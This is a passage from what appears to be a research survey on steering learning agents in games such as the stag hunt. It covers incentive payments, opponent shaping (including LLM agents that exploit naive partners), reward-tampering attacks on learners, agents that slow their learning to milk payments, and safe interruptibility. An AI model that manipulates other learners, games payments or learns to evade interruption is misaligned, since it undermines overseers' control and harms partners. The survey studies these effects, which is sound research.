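| Three agents, lone hunter loses 6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents, lone hunter loses 6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone carried a heavy penalty, although about four in five runs still ended in foraging. They may have hurt slightly in the mildest version, but with this many runs, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder.

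Wang and colleagues say the gains arise because early gifts reduce the risk of hunting. This cannot be the full explanation for the one-round game, because a gift arrives whatever the recipient does and so raises the payoffs of hunting and foraging equally. The gains must come from the way the agents learn, perhaps because large gifts disturb the early estimates enough to move some pairs out of the foraging basin. In a repeated game, agents could make their behavior depend on receiving gifts, which Wang and colleagues note may create new equilibria.

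### Making one learner care about its partner

A designer who controls only one agent can change the reward that agent maximizes. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) have an agent maximize (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1/2 weights both rewards equally.

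In the running stag hunt, this change has the same effect on the agent's choice as a bonus of 3α for hunting stag. If the partner hunts stag, joining in doesn't lower the agent's own payoff and gives the partner 4 instead of 0. If the partner hunts hare, the agent's choice doesn't affect the partner's payoff. The agent therefore prefers stag when the chance that the partner hunts stag is above 3(1 − α)/4, which is 75% for a selfish agent (α = 0) and 37.5% for one with α = 1/2.

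The partner remains selfish, but it learns from what the prosocial agent does. Suppose the prosocial agent starts out hunting stag half the time and both agents learn at the same speed under replicator dynamics. For the pair to reach stag, the partner must start out hunting stag more than about 63% of the time, compared with 92% if both agents were selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the stag basin grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. In their experiments with agents that learned by policy gradient, making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

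In larger groups, the benefit of prosocial agents depends on who plays with whom. In a group of five where one central agent played with each of the others, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone hunted stag. A single prosocial agent had little influence when all five played with one another. In a minimum-effort game, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

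Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested games that agents had to learn from images. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point, or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2. Making one agent prosocial helped agents learn to wait, because agents moving at random often come across mature plants, and waiting is easy to learn with a partner that waits. In a grid version of the stag hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chases the nearest agent and injures anyone who meets it alone, and two inexperienced agents seldom reach it together, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it.

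The agents in these experiments stayed prosocial throughout. In a stag hunt, a designer could make the prosocial agent selfish again once both agents were well inside the stag basin, and stag would still be its best choice. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the partner would learn to exploit the prosocial agent while the prosocial reward lasted, and both would defect after it ended.

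## Payments that shrink toward zero

An operator can promise to pay a player only if that player does its part and the others do not. If the promise persuades everyone to do their part, the operator rarely has to pay.

### A promise that rarely falls due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first version 2003) studies an outside party that can influence a game only by promising payments that depend on what the players do. It cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. The paper assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better.

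In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone with the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone with the slow one gets 4. Sharing halves these payoffs to 3 and 2. The game has two equilibria, because either agent could be the one with the fast provider. The outside party promises to pay agent 1 10 units if both choose fast, and to pay agent 2 the same amount if both choose slow. Fast is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and slow is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. The agents therefore choose different providers, and the outside party owes nothing.

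Monderer and Tennenholtz also worked out the cost of bringing about any chosen outcome in this way. The cost is the sum of the most each player could gain by switching alone, so it is zero exactly when the outcome is an equilibrium. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each of the two players gains 1 point by abandoning mutual cooperation, so cooperation costs 2 points in every round.

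In the running stag hunt, an operator could promise 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag alone and 0.1 to each of two hunters who hunt stag together. A hunter's payoffs become:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now the better choice whatever the partner does, so hare no longer has a basin of attraction. Once both hunt stag, the operator pays each of them 0.1 per round. A flat bonus with the same effect would have to exceed 3 for each hunter in every round.

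### How small the payments can get

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) applies such promises to players that learn by repetition. It assumes only that the players are no-regret learners and that the operator knows a limit on their regret.

A typical no-regret learner's total shortfall after T rounds is about √T. Let the small bonus be α, so that a lone stag hunter receives 3 + α. Each time a learner hunts hare, it loses at least α compared with hunting stag. It can therefore hunt hare at most √T/α times, which is a share of 1/(α√T) of all rounds. The operator's average payment to each learner is at most

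α + 3/(α√T).

A smaller α reduces the first term but increases the second, because learners take longer to notice a small advantage. The sum is lowest when α is √3 × T^(−1/4), which gives these upper limits:

| Rounds | Bonus α | Share of hare hunting | Average payment per learner | Total per learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.173 | 5.8% | 0.35 | 3,500 |
| 1 million | 0.055 | 1.8% | 0.11 | 110,000 |
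| 100 million | 0.017 | 0.6% | 0.035 | 3.5 million |

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove the same rate for any normal-form game, in which all players act once and at the same time. The target can be any equilibrium in which each player plays one action with certainty. Both the average payment and the distance between play and the target fall at least as fast as T^(−1/4). The total payment keeps growing, but more slowly than T.

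The operator can promise even less in the stag hunt, because hunting stag together is a strict equilibrium. It can pay 4 points to a lone stag hunter and nothing to a matched one. Stag then earns at least 1 point more than hare in every round, so each learner hunts hare at most √T times. Over 10,000 rounds, the operator pays each learner at most 400 points, compared with 3,500 in the table. The bonus for matched hunters matters when a player could leave the equilibrium without losing anything.

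A fixed total budget, however large, fails if the game lasts long enough. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove this with a pair of learners in a two-action coordination game. After an initial period, the pair plays the equilibrium the operator doesn't want whenever it is still an equilibrium under the offered payments. Otherwise, the pair picks an outcome for which the operator must pay more than half a point. An operator with a budget of 100 points can pay for this at most 200 times. Counting the initial period, the pair plays the unwanted equilibrium in all but 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts, and still meets the no-regret standard.

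Bonuses withdrawn at a set time did work in the earlier examples, because those learners followed a known rule that kept them in the stag basin. But a guarantee for all no-regret learners must also cover a pair that goes back to hare together as soon as the promise ends. That pair would have no regret either, since hare is the best reply to hare.

### Sequential games

In a game with several moves, the operator may see only the moves that players actually made, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show why this matters with a sequential stag hunt for n players. Usually, one randomly chosen player acts alone and earns 0.5 for hare or nothing for stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), all n players act in turn, starting from a random player. Each earns 1 if everyone chooses stag, but as soon as someone chooses hare, the game ends and everyone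 earns nothing. Players do not know which situation they are in.

Suppose everyone chooses hare. To persuade one player to switch, the operator must make up for the 0.5 that the player loses when acting alone. It could pay for choosing stag alone, but players still act alone after everyone has switched, so those payments would never shrink. The only other useful time to pay is when this player opens a group hunt with stag and the next player ends it with hare. That happens only 1/n as often as the player acts alone, so the payment must exceed n/2. With 100 players, the payment must be above 50, although nobody can earn more than 1 in the game itself. No fixed cap on single payments is therefore enough for every game.

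The solution is to let the cap on payments grow with the number of rounds, T. The operator pays everyone a small bonus if all the moves it saw followed the target. If someone departed from the target, the operator pays a large amount to each player who followed it. When the bonus shrinks like T^(−1/8) and the large payment grows like T^(1/8), the average payment falls at least as fast as T^(−1/8), and the distance from the target still falls like T^(−1/4). At a rate of T^(−1/8), reducing the upper bound on the average payment tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

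The experiments went much better than these limits suggest. Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the method on a simplified three-player poker, a small version of Battleship, a ride-sharing game, and a game in which a smuggler can bribe a sheriff. Steering brought the learners to the best equilibrium in every game, and in most cases a cap of 8 or less was enough to reach it exactly. Higher caps worked faster but cost more. The researchers computed the target in advance and adjusted the bonus according to how far the learners still were from it, because the settings in the proof are too extreme for practical use. All the learners used CFR+, a standard no-regret method for such games, so the results give little evidence of how other learners would respond.

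### Equilibria that need advice

Some equilibria require players to randomize, and payments alone cannot always produce them. Suppose two players each gain 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they don't. The operator wants them to differ as often as an equilibrium allows, which is half the time, when both choose at random. But the players can settle on matching instead, where they have no regret. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the operator would have to pay each player at least 2 in every round.

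The operator can solve this problem by giving advice. Each round, it flips a separate coin for each player and privately recommends the resulting action. Following the recommendation is then a definite strategy, so the operator can promise payments for it just as it did for hunting stag. A player who ignores the advice loses nothing in the game itself but misses the small bonus, so following it is the better choice. The method also works when the recommendations depend on one another or on information that only the operator has.

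In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) studied two investors who do not know whether conditions are good or bad, and an operator who does. They prove that the operator cannot reach some outcomes that are not equilibria by combining public signals with shrinking payments, and must instead pay at least a constant amount per round. A signal before the first round can give the investors better starting probabilities, but this speeds up learning only by a constant factor.

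### Learning what the players want

These promises require the operator to know the players' payoffs. It might try to discover them by raising the payment for an action until a learner switches to it. But no-regret learners respond to their whole history, so earlier payments can delay the switch for a long time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. The operator keeps the sum of the payments for all actions fixed, and after each round it shifts payment away from the actions the learner is using. The learner moves toward whatever now pays more, and the operator then reduces that payment. On average, the payments settle at levels that make every action worth the same to the learner.

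Suppose a player's partner in a stag hunt always hunts hare, and the payments for the player's two actions add up to 4. The payments average about 3.5 for stag and 0.5 for hare, because the player then gets a total of 3.5 from either action. From the difference between the payments, the operator can infer that hare is worth 3 more than stag. It cannot infer the absolute payoffs, but it does not need them because learners respond only to differences.

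To measure what the hunter gains when the partner hunts stag, the operator must keep the partner hunting stag. The operator signals the partner to do so and pays it well for obeying. The method assumes that learners have no regret under each signal separately, so what happened under one signal does not distort what they do under another.

Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. The payments during this phase are not small, but the phase takes up a shrinking share of a long game. The operator then steers the players toward whatever gives it the highest value after payments, and its average result is within order T^(−1/4) of the best possible. The best plan may include permanent payments. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, an operator that gains more than 2 points per round when both players cooperate rather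 than defect does better by permanently paying them to cooperate than by letting them defect.

The number of rounds also grows with a power of the number of joint actions, which is 4 for two hunters but more than a million for twenty. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the number of rounds needed. For two players with two actions each, the part of the estimate that depends on the size of the game falls from 32,768 to 32, ignoring constants. The method also handles sequential games in which the operator sees only the path of play and must find the best equilibrium while steering, a case that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open. Average payments fall as T^(−1/8), and the distance from the target falls as T^(−1/4).

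Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, extended steering to very large populations whose rewards the operator does not know. Their method requires learners to have little regret over every stretch of rounds as well as over the whole game. This is stronger than the usual no-regret assumption, which allows a learner that has done well early to choose badly for a long time afterwards.

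### Learners that respond only to the present

In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) doubt that the no-regret assumption suits people, who give too much weight to recent experience. They study Markovian agents, whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and rewards, as in replicator dynamics. The operator knows the game but not the learning rule, which it must identify from a list of candidates while steering. It gets only one attempt because it cannot reset the learners.

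In one experiment, two learners played a stag hunt for 500 steps. The operator did not know whether their average learning rate was 0.7 or 1.0. The table shows how often each payment plan brought the learners to within 0.01 of the best total payoff, along with its total cost:

| Payment plan | Slower learners | Cost | Faster learners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slower learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
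| Designed for faster learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to what it observes | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The plan designed for the wrong learning rule either wasted money or usually failed, while the adaptive plan did almost as well as the right plan under both rules. A fixed budget of about 11 points was enough because the learning rule was one of two known possibilities. In this version of the game, stag is the better choice once the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time, so learners past that point would keep hunting stag without further payments.

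Another experiment included agents that slow their learning when payments are high, so that they collect payments for longer. The operator needed ten agents to choose the same action, and any of them might behave this way. The operator could not identify these agents with small payments, because all the agents respond alike below a certain amount. Huang and colleagues trained a plan to tell the types apart, and it did so almost perfectly within 30 steps, while randomly varying the payments took more than 300.

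### Altering payoffs to harm the players

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2022) studies a designer that can lower payoffs as well as raise them. The designer may be benevolent, or it may be an attacker that uses the same mathematics to tamper with the rewards learning programs receive. The designer pays for a change only when a player receives the altered payoff.

A designer who can lower payoffs as well as raise them can also steer players to outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses 1 and the silent partner loses 5. The designer changes only these last two losses, to 2.5 for the betrayer and 1.5 for the silent partner. Staying silent is now better whatever the other prisoner does. Once both stay silent, they receive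 their original payoffs and the designer pays nothing. With bonuses alone, the designer would have to pay for this outcome in every round.

The attack is harder if the target outcome already gives a player the worst possible payoff, because the designer cannot make the alternatives worse. In rock-paper-scissors, Ma and colleagues made one player keep choosing rock against paper. The designer first gives the rock player a better payoff for this outcome than the real game does, then gradually changes the game until that player gets the losing payoff whatever it plays. At each stage, rock remains slightly better than the alternatives, by a margin that shrinks slowly enough for the learner to keep choosing it.

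The learners used EXP3.P, a no-regret method that needs to see only its own payoffs. The table shows averages over five runs:

| Rounds | Both prisoners silent | Cost per round | Rock against paper | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 0.71 | 34% | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 94% | 0.28 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 98% | 0.09 | 76% | 0.73 |
| 10 million | 99% | 0.03 | 88% | 0.40 |

An intervention can still be in effect when its cost is near zero. The prisoners stay silent because anyone who betrayed would still receive the altered payoffs. The removal test therefore requires withdrawing the promise or threat itself. An investigator who looked only for recent payments could mistake this outcome for an equilibrium of the original game.

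### Regret, trust and collusion

Many standard learning algorithms are no-regret, so the assumption is reasonable for programs that use one of them, but much less reasonable for the pricing programs described earlier, which stop exploring. A program that never tries stag cannot learn that the operator would pay 3.1 for hunting it alone, so the operator must make its offer while the learners are still exploring.

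Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the operator can see the players' actions and that the players believe its promise. A program that learns only from its rewards responds to payments it has already received, so no trust is required. People who reason about the game must believe that the operator could pay if many others failed to cooperate. Suppose 1,000 hunters meet in random pairs and half of them hunt stag. Under the promise of 3.1 and 0.1, the operator owes about 800 points per round, compared with 100 once everyone hunts stag. It needs reserves for the larger amount even if it expects to pay only the smaller one. Sequential games can require much larger reserves, because a single payment may have to be many times the game's own payoffs.

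A promise can also give players a reason to collude. In the example of the two service providers, the agents earn 10 in total if they choose as the outside party wants. If both choose the fast provider, they earn 16 in total, including the promised 10. Agent 2 gets only 3 instead of 4, but agent 1 could give it a share of its 13. The outside party would then pay 10 in every round for the outcome it wanted to prevent. The stag hunt promise does not have this weakness, because two hunters earn 8.2 in total by hunting stag together and only 6.1 if one hunts hare to trigger the larger payment.

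## One learner shaping another

A player in the game can steer its partner without making payments if it accounts for the partner's learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two players' interests largely agree.

### Looking one update ahead

A naive learner improves its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule, LOLA, under which a learner calculates its payoff after the partner's next update, taking into account how its own policy affects that update.

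Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that set the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. The learner's step size is δ, and η is the step size it assumes for its partner. The LOLA update is

Δθ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The first term is the ordinary gradient that a naive learner follows. The second multiplies how much the learner would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much the learner can influence the partner's next step.

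In the running stag hunt, if the players directly adjust their probabilities of hunting stag, p and q, the first player's ordinary slope is 4q − 3. Raising q increases that player's payoff at a rate of 4p, and raising p increases the partner's slope at a rate of 4, so the LOLA slope is 4q − 3 + 16ηp. If both players start at 0.70, the ordinary slope is −0.2 and they drift toward hare. With η at 0.05, the LOLA slope is +0.36. One LOLA learner is then enough to bring both players to stag, because its probability passes 0.75, where the partner's slope turns positive, before the partner's probability has fallen far.

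In the one-round prisoner's dilemma from earlier, the second term is zero. The partner gains 1 by defecting whatever the learner does, so the learner cannot influence the partner's next update. Repeating the game changes this, because the learner can respond to what the partner did last time.

Suppose the learner cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and with probability b after its partner defects. A partner that cooperates gives up 1 point now and gains an average of 3(a − b) in the next round, because the learner's cooperation is worth 3 points to it. If the next round counts almost as much as this one, the partner does better by cooperating when a − b is above about a third. The learner benefits when its partner cooperates, so the LOLA term raises a and lowers b. This moves the learner toward tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.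 A naive learner whose partner does not yet reciprocate loses a point by cooperating, so it lowers both a and b.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and pairs of naive learners −1.98. When the LOLA learners had to estimate the slopes from play, their average fell slightly to −1.17. In the Coin Game, LOLA learners with access to their partner's parameters picked up coins of their own color about 80% of the time. Those that had to infer the partner's policy from its moves did so about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% rate of agents that take every coin.

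### Successors, and language models

LOLA looks only one update ahead, assumes that the partner is naive, and requires the partner's parameters and payoffs, or estimates of them. Researchers later relaxed these requirements. *LOQA* (2024) describes Stable Opponent Shaping as a blend of LOLA and a rule with stronger convergence guarantees. M-FOS (2022) treats the partner's whole training run as one long game and learns by trial and error how to influence it. LOQA itself uses estimates of how the partner values its actions.

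Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went further and had a program learn the update rule itself. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and experience. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it brought a naive partner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while the shaper cooperated in only 16.4%. When they replayed the matches with the shaper fixed at its final policy from the start, the partner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The shaper's final strategy therefore gives a partner little reason to cooperate, and the earlier cooperation came from how the shaper changed its behavior as the partner learned.

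The learned rule had the best average score in tournaments across five games, but the field's results are still fragile. In the Coin Game, the rule turned into ordinary reinforcement learning and did no shaping. Lee and colleagues left two earlier methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, out of the tournaments because neither passed the team's reproduction checks. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), whose method targets a partner's beliefs instead of its parameters, reports gains in controlled games but unreliable results in richer ones with hidden roles.

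LOLA itself is impractical for language models because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the M-FOS approach instead, using two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The naive copy updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five such episodes, so it could learn how its play affected the other's training, and it saw a running count of past outcomes. The table gives average payoffs per round after training:

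| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, nine of ten naive pairs settled on hare, while all five pairs with a shaper settled on stag. The stag outcome is an equilibrium, so it should last without the shaper. The same is true of the outcome in Chicken, where the shaper goes straight and its partner swerves. The prisoner's dilemma result is not an equilibrium, because the partner could have done better by always defecting, which guarantees it 1 point per round. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these payoffs with both policies frozen, but a partner that kept learning and exploring should eventually find the better reply.

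The experiment used one small model, which chose single-word moves in games with two actions. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used richer games, including one in which models negotiate in writing over how to split coins. Ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in all three games the researchers tried. They then trained models with Advantage Alignment, which avoids LOLA's second derivatives. It favors actions that help the partner when the learner has been doing better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when the learner has been doing worse. The resulting models earned more together than greedy ones, and a frozen copy withstood a naive learner trained to exploit it. The training requires access to every player's rewards, so it is better suited to a developer who controls all the agents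 than to one who controls a single agent.

### Enlarging the cooperative basin

These experiments mostly report payoffs. Shcherbinin and colleagues studied more directly how shaping changes the basins of attraction. They used Meta-MAPG, a 2021 method that looks several updates ahead, and split its correction to the ordinary policy gradient into two terms. The own-learning term accounts for how a learner's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for its effect on the other learners' later updates.

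Only the peer-learning term is generally nonzero at an equilibrium. Suppose two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium each produces 4 and earns 16. Neither firm can gain by changing its own output, so the profit slope it follows is zero, which makes the own-learning term zero too. But each firm would earn more if its rival produced less, and a rival responds to a larger output by producing less. The peer-learning term therefore still pushes both firms to produce more.

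Shcherbinin and colleagues trained learners in a stag hunt from a grid of 441 starting points. The share that ended in mutual stag hunting rose from 27.0% with the ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% with the full correction. The correction rescued 72 starting points that had usually led to hare and lost none that had usually led to stag. They also ran each term separately, with 100 matched runs per method:

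| Update rule | Stag hunt: ended in stag | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: ended in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for the whole gain in the stag hunt. Larger updates do not explain the gain, because giving the ordinary learner steps of matching size left it at 27.2%. A stronger correction had a larger effect, and at the highest strength tested, 62.8% of starting points led to stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between 32% and 37% is well within chance.

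A correction that stays on can leave the learners worse off. If both firms in the example above follow the LOLA rule with η at 0.5, they settle at an output of 4.8 each and earn about 11.5 instead of 16. This is not an equilibrium of the game they are playing, since either firm could earn more by cutting its output. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose a schedule they call "shape-then-cool", in which the correction runs until the learners are in the target basin and then fades out. They prove that learners converge to the original equilibrium if they are inside the guaranteed region when the fading starts and stay there.

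Fading out the correction during training tests whether its effect lasts after removal, and in the stag hunt it did. Across 80 runs of 2,000 steps, 42.5% ended in stag with the fading schedule, 41.25% with a permanent correction and 31.25% with none. But the stag hunt is an easy case. Its two stable equilibria lie at the extremes, where everyone or no one hunts stag, so a modest correction cannot shift them. The experiment shows that fading does no harm in this game, but not that it is needed.

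The authors acknowledge that their proof that the basin grows requires the correction to point toward the target near the equilibrium, a condition they could check only indirectly and cannot guarantee in other games. With neural networks, the effect nearly disappeared. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked that two cooks can complete only together, the peer-learning term gave the highest average score, but one run out of 25 accounted for almost all of that average, and the median was zero. The fading schedule produced no successful runs there, probably because the correction ended at a fixed time, before the learners had reached a good basin.

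### Guiding a single agent

An operator who controls one agent in a team can give it an extra goal and let the others adapt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes the others' learning problem easier. In an unguided team, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, which depend in turn on its own. Guiding one agent removes this circular dependence. For example, if one hunter reliably hunts stag, the other only has to find the best response to that.

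The chosen agent receives the team's reward plus a reward for the extra goal, while its teammates receive only the team's reward. The chosen agent also has an added network module that processes its observations and its progress toward the extra goal. Liu and colleagues tested this in a navigation task and in Hanabi, where the extra goal was to follow "5 Save", a convention human players use for hints. They ran each method five times.

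The guided agent followed the convention, and the team scored well at the game. Teams of independent learners with one guided agent did about as well as teams trained centrally, and sometimes better. Without the added module, the reward for the extra goal still produced the convention, but the team scored worse. Guiding every agent left the score about the same and often failed to establish the convention, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of giving several agents goals that do not conflict.

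The team's score is better evidence that the teammates adapted, because only the guided agent earned the reward for following the convention. The extra goal must be compatible with the team's main task, and the operator needs to know how the agents' decisions depend on one another. Liu and colleagues kept the guidance in place, so their results do not show whether the convention would last without it. If the convention is one of the game's equilibria, as they assume, it probably would.

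### Committing first

A player can also use a partner's learning purely for its own benefit. Suppose only one of the two firms uses the LOLA rule, with η at 0.5. That firm settles at an output of 6 and its naive rival at 3, so they earn 18 and 9 respectively. Economists call this the Stackelberg equilibrium, the best a player can get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other reply.

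A patient player that knows the learner's payoffs can reach this outcome against any no-regret learner. It keeps playing the strategy it would commit to, and the learner must end up playing a best reply in nearly every round, or its regret would keep growing. The player has to adjust its strategy slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Deng and two colleagues proved in 2019 that this gets the player arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff, under mild conditions on the game.

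Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a player cannot, in general, steer a learner to a Stackelberg equilibrium if the player knows only that the learner is no-regret. One example of the difficulty is an inspector who wants to get a firm to comply with a rule using as few inspections as possible. The firm is better off complying once the chance of an inspection exceeds either 20% or 60%, depending on its payoffs, which the inspector does not know.

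A firm whose true threshold is 20% can act as if it were 60% by breaking the rule while the inspector tries a rate of 30%. If the inspector soon gives up and moves to 60%, the firm complies from then on. Its early violations barely lower its average payoff, so it still counts as a no-regret learner, but the inspector inspects more than necessary for the rest of the game. If the inspector instead stays at 30% for a large share of the game, it loses heavily if the threshold really is 60%. Whatever the inspector does, some no-regret firm makes it fall short by a constant amount per round in one of the two cases.

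An outside mediator can learn what players want by paying them, but a player can learn this only through its own moves. Those can be enough if the player knows more about how the learner updates. Suppose the firm always shifts its behavior in the direction that raises its payoff. Its compliance then rises when inspections are above its threshold and falls when they are below, so the inspector can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that steering works against such a learner if it has two actions, and against a broader family of gradient methods if the player knows their settings. In both cases the player first estimates the learner's payoffs, then commits to a strategy with a margin for error.

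A program can also find a good commitment by trial and error. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a fixed policy to earn as much as possible over a partner's entire course of learning. Across 12 two-player games, it matched the best of several standard strategies in 11 and clearly beat them all in the other, the prisoner's dilemma.

A Stackelberg outcome lasts only as long as the commitment, unless it is also an ordinary equilibrium. In the stag hunt, one player's commitment to stag leads both to hunt stag, and they have no reason to stop when the commitment ends. The leading firm in the example, however, could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5 while its rival stayed at 3. If it returned to ordinary learning, it would start cutting its output, its rival would expand, and both would return to 4.

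### When both sides shape

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shaping works best when both players do it. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a naive learner averaged −1.99 against another naive learner and −1.54 against a LOLA learner. Switching to LOLA raised these averages to −1.28 and −1.04, so it helped against both kinds of partner. A more elaborate version, which assumes that the partner uses LOLA, averaged −1.17 against a LOLA learner, so trying to anticipate the other player further brought no gain.

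The two firms get the opposite result. Shaping raises a firm's profit from 16 to 18 if its rival is naive, but when both firms do it, each earns about 11.5 because each expands, expecting the other to cut back. *COLA* (2022) describes this kind of behavior as "arrogant", since LOLA learners assume they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. The paper's method, also called COLA, is designed to remove this inconsistency.

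The same mistake does more harm in Chicken. When Lee and colleagues had each method play Chicken against a copy of itself, M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, had the two lowest scores. Both go straight, so they crash into any opponent that does not yield. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because both had trained only against naive learners, which do yield.

The choice of training partners may also explain why mutual shaping leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that remember the whole game so far. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They had to work out during each game what kind of partner they faced, and they ended up cooperating with each other.

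Weis and colleagues traced this result in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to adapt to each partner within a game, which made it exploitable. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to get it to cooperate while giving less in return. When two such exploiters trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated most of the time. Agents that trained only against each other ended in mutual defection. So did agents told at the start whom they were facing, because they no longer needed to adapt during the game and their partners therefore could not shape their behavior.

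## Interruptions and overridden actions

Overriding a learner's actions can unintentionally tip a game toward one convention. A supervisor or a safety system may replace the action a learner picked with another, for reasons unrelated to the game, such as rain or a risk of collision. The other learners respond to the action that took place, so the override affects what they learn.

### Safe interruptibility for one agent

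*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it indoors. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay inside, even though carrying boxes in is the more important job.

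An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns to act as well as it could without further interruptions. This must hold in the limit of long training, for any trigger and any behavior the operator imposes, even as the probability that the agent obeys an interruption rises to 1.

Q-learning meets this standard if it explores enough. When it updates the value of going outside, it adds the value of the best action available there, which is carrying a box, even if the operator then makes the robot do something else. Sarsa, a related method, adds the value of the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimate for going outside. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having its update use an action drawn from its own policy instead.

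The definition does not carry over to several agents. It compares what an agent learns with the best possible policy, but in a game the best policy depends on what the other agents do. An agent that nobody interrupts can also still learn from interruptions of its partners.

### What a partner learns from overrides

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in front and Bob behind, with no room to pass. Each car is rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized slightly for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind.

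Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because the time it saves outweighs the penalty. Bob never interrupts his own car, so a guarantee about how it responds to its own interruptions would not help. If it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could use his braking to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit.

A matching game shows how overrides can choose a convention. Two players each choose action 0 or action 1, and both earn 1 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Suppose an operator forces the first player to take action 1 in a share t of rounds, and the player takes it with probability p in the remaining, free rounds. Its partner then meets action 1 with probability

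t + (1 − t)p.

An independent learner prefers action 1 once this exceeds 1/2, which happens when

p > (1 − 2t) / (2(1 − t)).

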